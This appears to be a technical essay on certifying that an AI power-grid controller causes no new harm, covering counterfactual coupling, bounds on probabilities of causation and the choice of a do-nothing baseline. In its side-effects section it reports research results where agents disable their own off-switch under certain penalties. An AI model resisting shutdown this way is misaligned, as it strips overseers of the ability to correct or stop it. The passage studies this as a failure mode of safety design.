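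*Counterfactuals Modulo Temporal Logics* (Finkbeiner and Siber, 2023) leaves out probability and builds on the philosopher David Lewis's theory of counterfactuals. Roughly, "if A had happened, B would have happened" is true if B holds in all the possible worlds with A that are most similar to the actual one. "If A had happened, B might have happened" is true if B holds in some of them. In the paper, each world is an infinite trajectory. In one example, an elevator shuttles forever between the bottom and middle floors of a three-storey building. If it had at some point moved up twice in a row, it would have reached the top.

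When trajectories are infinite, there may be no most similar one, only an endless series of ever more similar ones. Two changes can also be impossible to rank by similarity, such as a different action at step 0 and a different action at step 1. Finkbeiner and Siber adapt Lewis's definitions to both cases and prove that a computer can still decide whether a counterfactual is true of a given trajectory. Their method could help explain an outage, but it can't express a probability limit such as one in ten thousand. It also finds alternatives by altering the trajectory, whereas Kazemi and colleagues rerun the model that produced it.

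### Running both policies in one model

A new-harm bound needs no new logic if the engineer changes the model instead. A twin model contains two copies of the system, one under the AI system's policy and one under the baseline, and both respond to the same chance events. Each of its states is a pair, so a condition on a state can refer to both copies. The bound for one household is then an ordinary PCTL formula:

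P≤0.0001 [ F=1440 ( harmed_AI ∧ ¬harmed_0 ) ]

The exact time matters because, with F≤1440, the formula would count a household that reaches four hours without power at 3 p.m. under the AI system and at 5 p.m. under the baseline, even though that household is harmed either way.

The cable that can be sound, strained or failed makes a small example. The baseline leaves a strained cable alone, and the AI system disconnects some customers to lighten the load. One way to share the chance events is to draw a single random number between 0 and 1 each hour and use it for both copies, with low numbers for good outcomes. When both cables are strained, this gives:

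| Random number | Cable under the AI system | Cable under the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.30 | Sound | Sound |
| 0.30 to 0.65 | Sound | Strained |
| 0.65 to 0.80 | Strained | Strained |
| 0.80 to 0.95 | Strained | Failed |
| Above 0.95 | Failed | Failed |

Each column has the same probabilities as before, so the AI system's cable still fails with probability 0.05 and the baseline's with 0.20. With this coupling, the AI system's cable is never in a worse condition than the baseline's, so new harm is impossible. If the copies drew separate random numbers, the probability that only the AI system's cable fails within three hours would be about 1.05%, or 105 times the ceiling. Both twin models contain the same two policies, each with its correct probabilities, so an engineer has to choose a coupling to build a twin model.

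A twin model is also much larger. A model with n states can have up to n² pairs. The cable's three states give nine pairs, although only six can occur with a shared random number. The network of a hundred lines has 5 × 10⁴⁷ joint states, and its twin has up to about 3 × 10⁹⁵. In a model with continuous variables, such as battery charge, the number of variables can double, for example from three to six. Kong and colleagues needed 32 hours to certify a single policy with five variables.

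Some of this growth is avoidable. The weather is the same in both copies, so the model needs to store it only once. A model with 100 kinds of weather and 1,000 network conditions has 100,000 states. A twin that duplicated everything would have up to 10 billion states, but one that shares the weather has at most 100 million.

Sampling avoids the growth almost entirely, because simulating a pair of trajectories takes only about twice as much computation as simulating one. If about 30,000 simulated pairs contain no new harm, the probability of new harm in the model is below one in ten thousand with 95% confidence. To get a proof instead of a confidence level, the engineer has to analyse the pairs directly, by recursion or with a certificate.

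### What ARIA asked of its specification language

In April 2024, ARIA invited proposals for the mathematical theory behind the language that Dalrymple's plan required. It offered up to £3.5 million in the first year, for an expected 10 to 16 projects. The call lists desirable features, most of them optional. World models should be able to combine probability with other kinds of uncertainty, and engineers should be able to assemble them from parts. The language should also have version control, so that a small change to a model requires only a small change to the proofs about it. The call also includes a long list of model types, among them structural causal models and Markov decision processes, and the language could represent "many, if not all" of them.

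For specifications, ARIA suggests in its call that the language "could" support proofs of linear inequalities between the probabilities of predicates at different times, including inequalities combined with "and" and "or". The language "may" support a richer probabilistic temporal logic. ARIA does not list counterfactual operators, although it warned that it was unlikely to fund work that fits badly with a causal approach to modelling.

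All three bounds can be written as linear inequalities on probabilities. Because the state includes a counter of minutes without power, a total-risk bound limits a single probability at the end of the day. An added-risk bound limits the difference between two probabilities. Dalrymple's formula evaluates the world model twice with the same ω, as a twin model does. On the twin model, the formula therefore limits the probability that somebody has come to harm by the end of the trajectory in one copy but not the other.

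## Whether evidence can settle the counterfactual probability

To certify a new-harm bound with a twin model, an engineer has to know which coupling holds for the real cable. Nobody can observe the coupling directly, because each hour happens once, under one policy.

### What the two separate risks allow

Write p₁ for the risk under the AI system, P(H_AI), and p₀ for the risk under the baseline, P(H_0). A randomised trial can measure both as precisely as its budget allows. Let q be the probability of new harm, P(H_AI and not H_0). The trial never records how the same household fares on the same day under both policies, so it doesn't determine q, but it does limit it:

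- New harm is part of the harm under the AI system, so q is at most p₁.
- New harm occurs only when the baseline would have avoided harm, so q is at most 1 − p₀.
- Harm under the AI system that isn't new would also have occurred under the baseline. Its probability is at most p₀, so q is at least p₁ − p₀.

Since q can't be negative either, the limits are

max(0, p₁ − p₀) ≤ q ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀)

*Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013; first published in 2000) derives these limits for causes and effects in general. It also shows that the limits are sharp, meaning that nobody can narrow them without further data or assumptions.

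For the household with a daily risk of 1.5% under the AI system and 2.0% under the baseline, q can be anything from 0 to 1.5%. Three couplings show how different the possibilities are:

| Coupling | Harmed under both | Only under the AI system (q) | Only under the baseline | Under neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm under the AI system only where the baseline also harms | 1.5% | 0 | 0.5% | 98.0% |
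| Independent outcomes | 0.03% | 1.47% | 1.97% | 96.53% |
| No overlap | 0 | 1.5% | 2.0% | 96.5% |

In every row, the AI system harms the household on 1.5% of days and the baseline on 2.0%, so a trial of any size would give the same results for all three. The first coupling meets a ceiling of 10⁻⁴, while the other two exceed it by factors of 147 and 150. Controllers A and B, which had the same added risk, correspond to the first and third rows. Dawid and Senn point out that the effect on an individual cannot be observed even after the outcome is known, and that data on other people can only set limits on it.

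A household that wants compensation for an outage has the same problem. Tian and Pearl define the probability of necessity as the probability that an effect would not have occurred without its supposed cause, given that both occurred. In a randomised trial of the AI system, this is q/p₁. Courts have often held a defendant responsible when exposure more than doubles a risk, and Tian and Pearl show that the probability of necessity is then above one half. In the district, the risk with the AI system is only 0.75 times the risk without it, and q/p₁ can be anything from 0 to 1, so the system may have caused all of the outages that harmed people while it was running, or none of them.

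### How the Gumbel-max encoding picks one answer

The sampling program for PCFTL avoids this range by fixing the coupling in advance, with the Gumbel-max encoding. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, proposed it for processes with discrete states. If the system is in state s and the controller takes action a, then

next state = the state j with the highest value of log P(j | s, a) + g_j

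where g_j = −log(−log u_j), and each u_j is a separate random number between 0 and 1. The numbers g_j are the background conditions. They stay the same when another policy takes over, while the probabilities P(j | s, a) may change.

Oberst and Sontag justify the encoding with a property they call counterfactual stability. Suppose that outcome i occurred, and that an alternative action would have changed the probabilities of the outcomes from P to P′. The alternative could not have led to a different outcome j if

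P′(i) / P(i) ≥ P′(j) / P(j)

The outcome would have been different only if the alternative action raised the probability of some other outcome by a larger factor than it did the actual outcome's. Suppose the strained cable fails even though the AI system has lightened its load. The probability of failure was 0.05, and under the baseline it would have been 0.20, four times as high. No other outcome would have been even twice as likely under the baseline, so the cable would have failed there too.

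Other mechanisms lack this property. Oberst and Sontag take a case with four outcomes, whose probabilities are 0.25, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.20 under the action taken and 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50 under an alternative. One can choose an outcome by laying the four end to end along a line from 0 to 1, each with a length equal to its probability, and seeing where a random point falls. If outcome 2 occurred and the order is 1, 2, 3, 4, the point lies between 0.25 and 0.50. Under the alternative, the same point falls in outcome 3. If the order is 1, 2, 4, 3, it falls in outcome 4. Outcome 3 is an odd answer, because the alternative makes it less likely and leaves outcome 2 as likely as before. Counterfactual stability rules it out. With Gumbel-max, the alternative would have led to outcome 2 again with a probability of about 77% and to outcome 4 with the remaining 23%.

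All three mechanisms give exactly the right probabilities for each action. A Markov decision process doesn't specify how the results of two actions in the same hour are related. An experiment can take only one action at a time, so it can only test each action's probabilities separately. Oberst and Sontag say that no data can distinguish Gumbel-max from another mechanism that reproduces the same probabilities.

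Counterfactual stability doesn't determine which mechanism to use either, because Gumbel-max isn't the only one that has it. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) notes this, and proves that Gumbel-max is the only mechanism for a class of processes from choice theory, in which each option gets a partly random score and the highest score wins. People may choose between products this way, but there is no obvious reason why a power line should fail this way.

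*Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms* (Lorberbom et al., 2021) suggests choosing the mechanism by a quantitative criterion, such as the lowest variance in the estimated difference between two policies. Minimizing variance is reasonable for an estimate but bad for a safety case, because it selects the mechanism with the least new harm. When the only outcomes are harm and no harm, the difference is 1 with probability q and −1 with probability q − (p₁ − p₀), so its variance rises with q, the probability of new harm.

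Gumbel-max is lenient in the same way. Oberst and Sontag prove that with two actions and two outcomes, counterfactual stability implies monotonicity, meaning here that the policy with the lower risk never causes harm that the other would have avoided. The probability of new harm is then max(0, p₁ − p₀), the lowest value consistent with the data. If an engineer models each day as a single draw between "harmed" and "not harmed", Gumbel-max gives Controller B a new-harm probability of zero, even though the controller cuts off 150 households that would have kept their power. In a model with many steps, the probability can exceed this minimum, but for the cable it is again zero.

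Oberst and Sontag intended a more modest use, picking out medical cases for doctors to review. In a simulation of sepsis treatment, they used the encoding to find the 10% of cases in which a patient had died but, according to a learned model, would most likely have lived under a different policy. A poor choice of coupling there wastes some of the doctors' time, but in a safety case it could get Controller B approved.

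### Assuming monotonicity

An engineer can also explicitly assume monotonicity, which means that the cause never prevents the effect in anyone. Tian and Pearl prove that, under this assumption, the probability that someone would have the effect with the cause but not without it is exactly p₁ − p₀, so a trial alone can determine q.

In the district, though, p₁ is less than p₀, so the AI system must prevent some harm. Monotonicity can then hold only if the system never causes new harm, which is what the engineer wants to prove. More generally, monotonicity in either direction makes q equal to max(0, p₁ − p₀), so it turns the new-harm bound into an added-risk bound.

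The assumption seems reasonable for a single cable, since a lighter load should not break a cable that would have survived a heavier one. It is much less reasonable for a whole district in a shortage, because the controller decides which streets go without power, and keeping one street connected can mean cutting off another.

### Dividing the cases into groups

Information about individual cases can narrow the range without an assumption of this kind. Kuroki (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, used such measurements to tighten Tian and Pearl's limits. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, derives the tightest limits on the share of people whom a change leaves worse off, given everything that researchers observed about them beforehand. Apply the limits above within each group x of similar cases, then average over the groups:

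average of max(0, p₁(x) − p₀(x)) ≤ q ≤ average of min(p₁(x), 1 − p₀(x))

Grouping can raise the lower limit a lot. If nine days in ten are calm and the controller increases the risk on those days from 1% to 1.9%, then q is at least 0.9 × 0.9%, or 0.81%, however well the controller does in storms. The risk averaged over all days could still be lower than under the baseline, so comparing only the averages might not show that q is above zero.

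Kallus applied the method to a French experiment that compared standard unemployment benefits with publicly and privately run job counselling. Moving people from private to public counselling slightly raised the share who found work within six months. The overall shares were consistent with nobody being worse off. But when Kallus accounted for what was known about the participants beforehand, the lower limit on the share made worse off rose above zero, so some people must have missed out on a job they would have found with private counselling. The same was true of moving people from standard benefits to either kind of counselling.

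The upper limit is harder to bring down when harm is rare. It falls only if p₁(x) + p₀(x) is above 1 in some group, which means that harm is very likely there. Dividing days into calm ones with a 1% risk under the AI system and stormy ones with a 6% risk leaves the upper limit at 1.5%. The baseline's risk in storms is 11%, so the two risks add up to only 17% on stormy days.

Suppose instead that the operator can identify severe storms, and that they occur on 200 days in 10,000:

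| | 200 storm days | 9,800 other days | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days of harm under the baseline | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Days of harm under the AI system | 130 | 20 | 150 |
| Most days of new harm possible | 20 | 20 | 40 |

Under the baseline, the household would have escaped harm on only 20 storm days, so at most 20 of the 130 harmful storm days can involve new harm. This lowers the upper limit from 1.5% to 0.4%, which is still 40 times the ceiling.

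Kallus also proves that grouping gives a single value for q if and only if the outcome under at least one policy is certain in nearly every group where the two policies differ. In his simulation, the range narrowed from between 0 and 50% to a single value of 25% as the measurements became more informative. This gives an operator reason to measure more of the background conditions. The better she can predict from the weather and the state of the equipment whether the baseline would fail, the less the coupling matters. She needs to measure things that neither policy influences, such as tomorrow's wind but not tomorrow's battery charge.

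### Adding records of what people chose

Records from ordinary operation can also add to what a trial shows, because people who choose for themselves often know something the researchers don't. Mueller and Pearl explain this in *Personalized Decision Making* (2022), using the limits Tian and Pearl derived for combining trials with records.

Suppose that for some years the district's engineers have used the forecast and their experience to decide each morning whether to run the AI system or the baseline, and a household has come to harm on 0.8% of days. A trial has shown that the AI system would harm the household on 1.5% of days if it always ran. So on at least 0.7% of days, the AI system would have caused harm, but none occurred because the baseline was running. The probability of new harm is therefore at least 0.7%, or 70 times the ceiling. The operator can work this out without knowing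 why the engineers chose as they did.

In general, if r is the rate of harm in the records, q is at least p₁ − r and at least r − p₀. Monotonicity requires r to lie between p₁ and p₀, so the records can also refute it. In Mueller and Pearl's medical example, men who choose for themselves recover more often than they would if all of them were treated or if none were, so the treatment must save some men and kill others. The trial alone puts the share killed between 0 and 21%, and adding the records fixes it at 21%.

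Such precision is unlikely for the district. Tian and Pearl also give upper limits for combined data, but when the risks are as low as 1.5% and 2.0%, the records can bring the upper limit below 1.5% only if one of the policies ran on fewer than 3.5% of days. As with grouping, when harm is rare, it is much easier to prove that new harm occurs than that it doesn't.

Better mathematics won't change this. *Identification of Probabilities of Causation* (2025) extends the limits to outcomes with more than two values, such as the number of hours without power. Shu and Li (2026), in *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation*, prove a single theorem that gives the sharp limits for all discrete outcomes from trials and records combined. Narrowing these limits further requires additional knowledge of causes. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) describes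 how even an incomplete diagram of what affects what can exclude some possibilities.

### Using physical equations

For the robot in the forbidden corner, the engineer could work out the noise exactly from the equation of motion, so no assumption about coupling was needed. The same is true of some of the district's behaviour. The controller is software, so the operator can rerun it with the same weather, demand and faults, or run the baseline with them instead. If the controller cuts off a street because of its own rule for sharing out power, the operator can find out whether the baseline would have done the same.

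Hidden causes whose effects depend on the policy remain difficult. A strained cable may fail under one load and survive another, and nobody has measured every flaw in it. Engineers can use evidence about how cables fail rather than about outcomes in the district. If laboratory tests show that a cable fails when its load exceeds its strength at that moment, and that the load doesn't change the strength, then both copies of the cable in a twin model should have the same strength. This leads to the coupling in which the AI system's cable never does worse than the other copy.

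Engineers could also design the controller so that the coupling matters less. Suppose the baseline leaves the batteries idle, and the AI system charges them only from surplus power, uses them in a shortage, and never opens a switch that the baseline would have left closed. If extra supply cannot itself cause a fault, then no household loses power that it would have had under the baseline. Engineers have to verify that the system follows these rules and that extra supply can't cause a fault, but they don't have to estimate q. However, these rules also prevent the system from disconnecting one street to keep the power on in ten others.

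### Limits that hold for every compatible causal model

An engineer who doesn't know enough about the mechanism to single out one coupling can calculate with all the couplings that remain possible. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025) do this one step at a time in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*. They represent the chance events of a step as the random draw of a table that gives the next state for every combination of state and action. Each causal model assigns its own probabilities to the possible tables, and it is compatible with the process if those probabilities reproduce the known transition probabilities. Linear optimisation then gives the highest and lowest counterfactual probabilities among the compatible models.

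That problem soon becomes enormous. The cable, with three states and two actions, has 3⁶ = 729 possible tables, and a process with 100 states and four actions has 10⁸⁰⁰. Lally and colleagues prove that the solution always reduces to a short formula. Say that a step with probability a occurred, and that a different state and action would have led to a certain outcome with probability b. If the two have no possible next states in common, the probability of that outcome under the same chance events is

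at least max(0, (a + b − 1)/a) and at most min(1, b/a)

Multiplying by a gives Tian and Pearl's limits again, with a = p₁ and b = 1 − p₀.

Where the possible next states overlap, Lally and colleagues narrow the range by assuming counterfactual stability and what they call counterfactual monotonicity, which differs from Tian and Pearl's assumption. Under counterfactual monotonicity, an outcome that occurred can't be less likely in the counterfactual case than it ordinarily would be, and one that could have occurred but didn't can't be more likely. Gumbel-max can violate this. In one small example, an outcome was possible in the observed step but didn't occur, yet Gumbel-max raises its probability from 0.60 to 0.65. Without any assumptions, that probability could be anything from 0 to 1, and with both it is exactly 0.60.

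An engineer can drop either assumption if it doesn't suit the system. Lally and colleagues tested how much this matters in two versions of a grid world, one with reliable moves and one with unreliable moves, as well as on a slippery frozen lake, in a simulation of sepsis treatment and in an aircraft task. The table gives the average width of the range for a single step, leaving out transitions that are impossible in the counterfactual case:

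| Environment | Both assumptions | Stability only | No assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world, reliable moves | 0.082 | 0.098 | 0.100 |
| Grid world, unreliable moves | 0.552 | 0.638 | 0.646 |
| Frozen lake | 0.307 | 0.353 | 0.359 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.138 | 0.140 | 0.140 |
| Aircraft | 0.180 | 0.190 | 0.190 |

The assumptions narrow the ranges only a little on average. How random the environment is affects their width far more, because there is less uncertainty when actions nearly always have the same effect.

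Lally and colleagues then searched for the policy with the best guaranteed result across all the compatible models. They compared it with a policy chosen using Gumbel-max, testing each policy in the compatible model where it does worst. Over 100 observed paths, their policy earned an average reward of 346 in the reliable grid world, against 304 for the Gumbel-max policy, and 1,660 against −85 in the sepsis simulation. Their method was 4 to 251 times faster because it uses formulas instead of random sampling.

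This first method requires exact transition probabilities. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, extend it to probabilities estimated from data. They start with a range for each transition probability and prove that the confidence level of these ranges carries over to the counterfactual ranges. In the reliable grid world, they calculate how well a good policy would have done on 100 paths recorded under a worse one. The good policy's true average reward is 333.

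| Simulated paths used to learn the model | Average lower limit | Average upper limit | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 183 | 398 | 215 |
| 100,000 | 228 | 392 | 164 |
| 1,000,000 | 241 | 389 | 148 |
| Exact probabilities | 249 | 387 | 138 |

A hundred times as much data narrows the range from 215 to 148, but even perfect knowledge of the probabilities would leave a range of 138. That remainder is due to the unknown coupling, and more paths of the same kind won't reduce it.

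Ignoring this uncertainty can make a remedy look easier than it is. Lally and colleagues also looked for the fewest actions that would have had to change to get a good result, whichever compatible model is true. The Gumbel-max method often gave too small a number. For one grid-world path that ended in a fire, changing a single action would have avoided the fire on most counterfactual paths, but none would have reached the goal. With two changes, over 60% of the counterfactual paths would have reached it.

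The same intervals could in principle support a new-harm bound. An engineer would simulate days under the AI system, pick out the harmful ones, and calculate for each the highest probability that the baseline would have avoided the harm. If harm occurs on 1.5% of days, a ceiling of 10⁻⁴ requires these probabilities to average less than 1 in 150. That target is hard to meet when the ranges are already 0.08 wide for a single step in the most predictable environment. Lally and colleagues also warn that loose ranges quickly compound over many steps, and the district's day has 1,440 steps.

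### Certifying the upper limit

Without estimating q, a cautious regulator might require its upper limit, min(p₁, 1 − p₀), to be below the ceiling, so that the bound holds under every coupling. But this limit equals p₁ whenever the two risks add up to less than one. For rare harm, the regulator would therefore be imposing a bound on total risk, p₁ < 10⁻⁴, and the baseline would make no difference. Controller A, whose total risk is 1.5%, would fail even though it newly harms nobody.

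A more permissive regulator might approve any system unless the evidence proves that its probability of new harm exceeds the ceiling. She would then compare the ceiling with the lower limit, max(0, p₁ − p₀), which amounts to an added-risk bound, and would approve Controller B. When only the two risks are known, a new-harm bound therefore becomes one of its rivals, and who has the burden of proof determines which one.

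Grouping the days makes the upper limit depend partly on the baseline. In the example with severe storms, the limit is 0.4% instead of 1.5%, because at least 110 of the 130 harmful storm days would also have been harmful under the baseline. This partly answers the complaint that a total-risk bound counts harm the system could not have prevented. But grouping removes harm from the count only in conditions where the baseline would almost certainly have failed. All 20 harmful days among the other 9,800 still count as possibly new, and they alone put the system at 20 times the ceiling.

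## What counts as doing nothing, and when the comparison misses harm

Added-risk and new-harm bounds both depend on what would happen if the AI system did nothing. Dalrymple's formula calls this policy DoNothing but doesn't define it, so somebody has to write it. That is easy for a system that gives occasional advice, since it can stay silent, but harder for a system that already controls something. If doing nothing means that an autopilot sends no commands, the aircraft will sooner or later crash and harm everyone on board. Measured against that baseline, an autopilot that flew into a mountain would cause no new harm and would meet the bound.

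### Systems that are already in control

This affects some of the main uses on Dalrymple's list of possible applications, such as autopilots and the real-time control of power grids. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives a milder example, in which an AI system is driving a car along a winding road and doing nothing at any moment means a crash. If the system is penalized only for effects that inaction would have avoided, it gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it too. Continuing to follow the road would be a better baseline, but Krakovna and colleagues point out that it is hard to define one like this without referring to the particular task.

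For the controller of the district's electricity supply, "nothing" could mean at least four things:

- **No output.** The system sends no commands, so the batteries stay idle and every switch stays where it is. Engineers can model this easily.
- **A backup controller.** Simpler software takes over. Engineers can run it in the world model, and some safety designs include one anyway.
- **Human operation.** Staff in a control room run the network, so the world model has to predict what they would do.
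- **Never having been deployed.** The world model has to cover everything that people would have done instead, such as building a second line.

The choice can reverse the verdict. The figures below are stipulated, and cover one household over 10,000 days.

| | Baseline: no output | Baseline: human operation |
|---|---|---|
| Days of harm under the baseline | 1,000 | 120 |
| Days of harm under the AI system | 150 | 150 |
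| Days of harm under both | 150 | 100 |
| Added risk | −8.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Probability of new harm | 0 | 0.5% |
| Added-risk bound with δ = 0 | Pass | Fail |
| New-harm bound of 10⁻⁴ | Pass | Fail |

The AI system is the same in both columns, and a total-risk bound would give it the same verdict in both.

A regulator deciding whether to replace a control room has good reason to use it as the baseline, since that is what households would otherwise have. Dalrymple's thesis similarly favors early applications where people already have some method of control, however costly or approximate, so that engineers can compare the new system with it. But this baseline can get worse. Ten years after the AI system takes over, the staff who knew the network may have left, and handing it back to people would cause far more outages than if those staff had stayed. If the baseline is a handover at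 the time of each comparison, the system meets the bound more easily every year without improving. A regulator can prevent this by using the control room as it was on a certain date, or by requiring the system to pass against several baselines.

### Baselines in research on side effects

Researchers had already faced this choice when they tried to stop AI systems from causing side effects. They wanted a general penalty for disturbing the surroundings, so that designers would not have to list everything a system must leave alone. At each step, the system receives

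reward for the task − β × distance between the actual state and the baseline state

where β sets how much side effects matter. Krakovna and colleagues explain the idea with a vase and an omelette. A robot that has to cross a room should walk around a vase, because the detour costs little. A robot that has to make an omelette should still break the eggs, because the reward outweighs the penalty.

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, take doing nothing to mean that nobody turns the AI system on. To make that world well defined, they imagine that the start signal passes through an unstable gas with a tiny chance of blocking it. The system then has to keep the future in which the signal gets through similar to the future in which it doesn't. They would describe both futures by millions or even billions of unrelated facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka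 and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. They hope that no system could gain much power without changing some of these facts. One practical difficulty they note is that people whose machine failed to start would probably try again.

Krakovna and colleagues compared three baselines in grid worlds:

| Baseline | The penalty compares the present state with | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
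| Starting state | The state when the system began | The system blocks changes that others make |
| Inaction from the outset | The state if the system had never acted | The system undoes its own good effects |
| Stepwise inaction | The state if the system had skipped only its latest action | The penalty misses delayed effects |

Their agent learned by trial and error over 10,000 attempts. They gave it various penalties and scored the results, with 1 for the best possible behaviour and 0 for the failure each world was built to reveal.

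In the first world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. The agent has to reach a goal, which it can do just as quickly without touching the dish. Once the person eats the sushi, the starting state can't be restored. With the starting-state baseline, agents therefore took the dish off the belt. They scored 0 under both of the more refined penalties tested, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. Both inaction baselines avoided the problem, because the person also eats the sushi if the agent does nothing.

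In another world, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. An agent without any penalty scored 0.98. If the baseline is inaction from the outset, the vase breaks in that baseline, so an intact vase counts as a side effect. Under many of the penalties, the agent took the vase off, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt, where it broke. Stepwise inaction removed this incentive because the agent is penalized only once for removing the vase, when it earns the reward.

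Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced the stepwise baseline. Their penalty measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals, which can be chosen at random:

penalty = Σ | Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(doing nothing) |

Here Qᵢ is the highest total reward the agent could obtain for goal i after that choice. The idea is that an agent that stays able to achieve many goals will probably also stay able to achieve the goal its designers should have given it. In their tests, as few as five random goals produced cautious behaviour.

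Turner and colleagues also give a precise example of a delayed effect. An agent will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. Its only other goal is to stay switched on, which earns one unit of reward per step, with each later step worth 0.996 times the one before. If the agent disables the switch now, it can collect 250 units. If it does nothing for one step, it can still disable the switch at the next, so it can collect 249. The penalty for disabling the switch is therefore 1, although the real difference between staying on and shutting down is 250. In the grid-world test of this situation, their agent disabled the switch.

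One remedy is to simulate further inaction from both the state after the action and the state after doing nothing, then compare the results. If the agent has put a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase breaks in the first simulation but not in the second, so the penalty includes the breakage. This requires a model that can predict the delayed effects.

### What these tests mean for the formula

Dalrymple's formula compares against inaction from the outset, because DoNothing replaces the AI system for the whole trajectory. But it doesn't encourage a system to undo its good effects, because it counts only harm, so there is no penalty for keeping a household's power on that the system could cancel by cutting it off. The formula does allow the system to undo them, though. If a storm would have cut a household off all day, the system can reconnect the family in the morning and disconnect them for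 five hours in the afternoon, and the formula counts no new harm, even if the family had cancelled a plan to stay with relatives.

The comparison can miss delayed harm when trajectories are short. Suppose each trajectory lasts one day, and the AI system empties the batteries late every evening to avoid outages before midnight. The next day's comparison starts both policies with empty batteries, so an outage that morning occurs under both and doesn't count as new harm. A two-day trajectory would reveal the harm, because the baseline would have left the batteries charged. Longer trajectories catch more delayed effects, but they also give the two versions of events more time to diverge unpredictably.

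One of the penalties that Krakovna and colleagues tested reached its maximum after any irreversible change, so it was the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. It failed with all three baselines in a world designed to test this. The words "some person" in Dalrymple's formula likewise make harm to one person count the same as harm to many. Krakovna and colleagues also found that some penalties that counted only losses led the agent to disable an off-switch, because staying on increased its abilities compared with doing nothing. A new-harm bound also counts only losses, so it gives no reason to reject a system that resists being switched off unless somebody comes to harm as a result.

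There is still no standard method for penalizing side effects. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of the field, concludes that even defining low impact raises serious problems, as does implementing it. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adapts the penalty of Turner and colleagues. It allows other scores in place of the Qᵢ and adjusts the penalty's weight while the system is running, which yields a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. The method still needs a baseline action to calculate the penalty, but the guarantee is closer to a total-risk bound than to a comparison with doing nothing, because it concerns how often bad outcomes occur.

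### Outages with more than one cause

Even with a well-chosen baseline, comparing against doing nothing misses harm that either of two systems would have caused alone. Suppose a street gets its power through two switches in a row, each run by a different AI system, and both systems wrongly open their switches at noon. If either system had done nothing, the other would still have cut the power, so neither counts as having caused new harm. Philosophers call this overdetermination. An added-risk bound misses the outage too, because the outage contributes equally to the probability of harm when the system acts and when it does nothing, and so cancels out. A total-risk bound counts the outage against both systems.

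The gap matters more as AI systems become common. If ten companies' purchasing systems would each have bought the last stock of a medicine, each company can truthfully say that the patients would have gone without it anyway.

Testing the systems together, with both replaced by their baselines at once, shows that the outage is new harm, because the street keeps its power under the joint baseline. But a regulator who doesn't know in advance which systems might overlap has to consider every group of them, and 20 systems form more than a million groups. Each company also needs a model of its competitors' controllers, which the competitors may not want to share, and a new system anywhere on the network can invalidate everyone's results.

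Joint tests also don't show which systems are responsible. A group made up of the two faulty systems and a harmless third one fails just as the faulty pair does. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2024) uses a definition of causation that excludes the harmless system. Several events can together form a cause if none of them is superfluous, and each event is then part of the cause. In the example, opening both switches caused the outage, so each opening was part of the cause and the third system's behavior was not.

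Larger groups tend to have worse baselines. If every controller in a region sent no commands, the whole grid might fail, leaving every household without power. No outage would then count as new, so anything would pass the joint test. The regulator therefore needs groups large enough to include systems that could cause the same harm, but small enough that the network still works when they send no commands.

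Harm can also go uncounted in cases of pre-emption, where a system causes harm shortly before something else would have. Beckers and colleagues describe a military drone that mistakes a refugee camp for a nearby rebel camp and bombs it, when the rebels were about to attack the refugees and kill them all. The drone clearly harmed the refugees, but its action counts as harmless when compared with doing nothing, because they would have died anyway. Similarly, a controller might cut off power to a street at 1:00 p.m., when a falling tree would have brought down the street's only line at 1:01.

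A more precise harm predicate can sometimes help. If harm means being dead by noon, and the rebels would have attacked at one o'clock, the bombing counts as new harm. For the street, a predicate for losing power by 1:00 p.m. would have the same effect, but it would also count a disconnection that hardly changed anyone's day.

### Three ways to define harm

Beckers and colleagues think that the comparison itself is at fault. Their definition has no do-nothing baseline. It uses a default utility, a level of well-being that the person could reasonably expect, and it asks what caused the outcome. An action harms someone if it meets two conditions:

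1. The person's actual outcome is worse than the default.
2. The action, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome rather than a better one.

The test for causation can hold some facts fixed as they actually were. The falling tree did not cut off the street's power, because the power was already out. If we hold that fact fixed and suppose that the controller left the switch alone, the street keeps its power. The controller therefore caused the outage and harmed the residents.

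They also define strict harm, which has a third condition: the alternative would not really have led to anything worse. In their example, an autonomous car finds a stationary vehicle ahead and will hit it within eight seconds, but its manufacturer allows drivers ten seconds to take over. The car steers into a safety fence and injures its driver, Bob. Let his utility be 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if the car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the other vehicle, and let the default be 1.

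Suppose first that the car can only steer into the fence or carry on. The car harmed Bob, because his utility of 0.5 is below the default and steering into the fence caused his injury. Steering counts as the cause because, if we hold fixed the fact that the car did not hit the other vehicle, Bob would have been unhurt had it not steered into the fence. But the car did not strictly harm him, because carrying on would actually have led to the worse collision and a utility of 0.

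Bob claims that the car could have alerted him, and that he would then have swerved around the obstacle. If he is right, this third option gives a utility of 1, and the car strictly harmed him by choosing the fence. The definition doesn't settle whether he is right, but it shows exactly what he and the manufacturer disagree about. Under a new-harm bound on injuries, choosing the fence counts as new harm if the baseline is alerting Bob, but not if it is carrying on.

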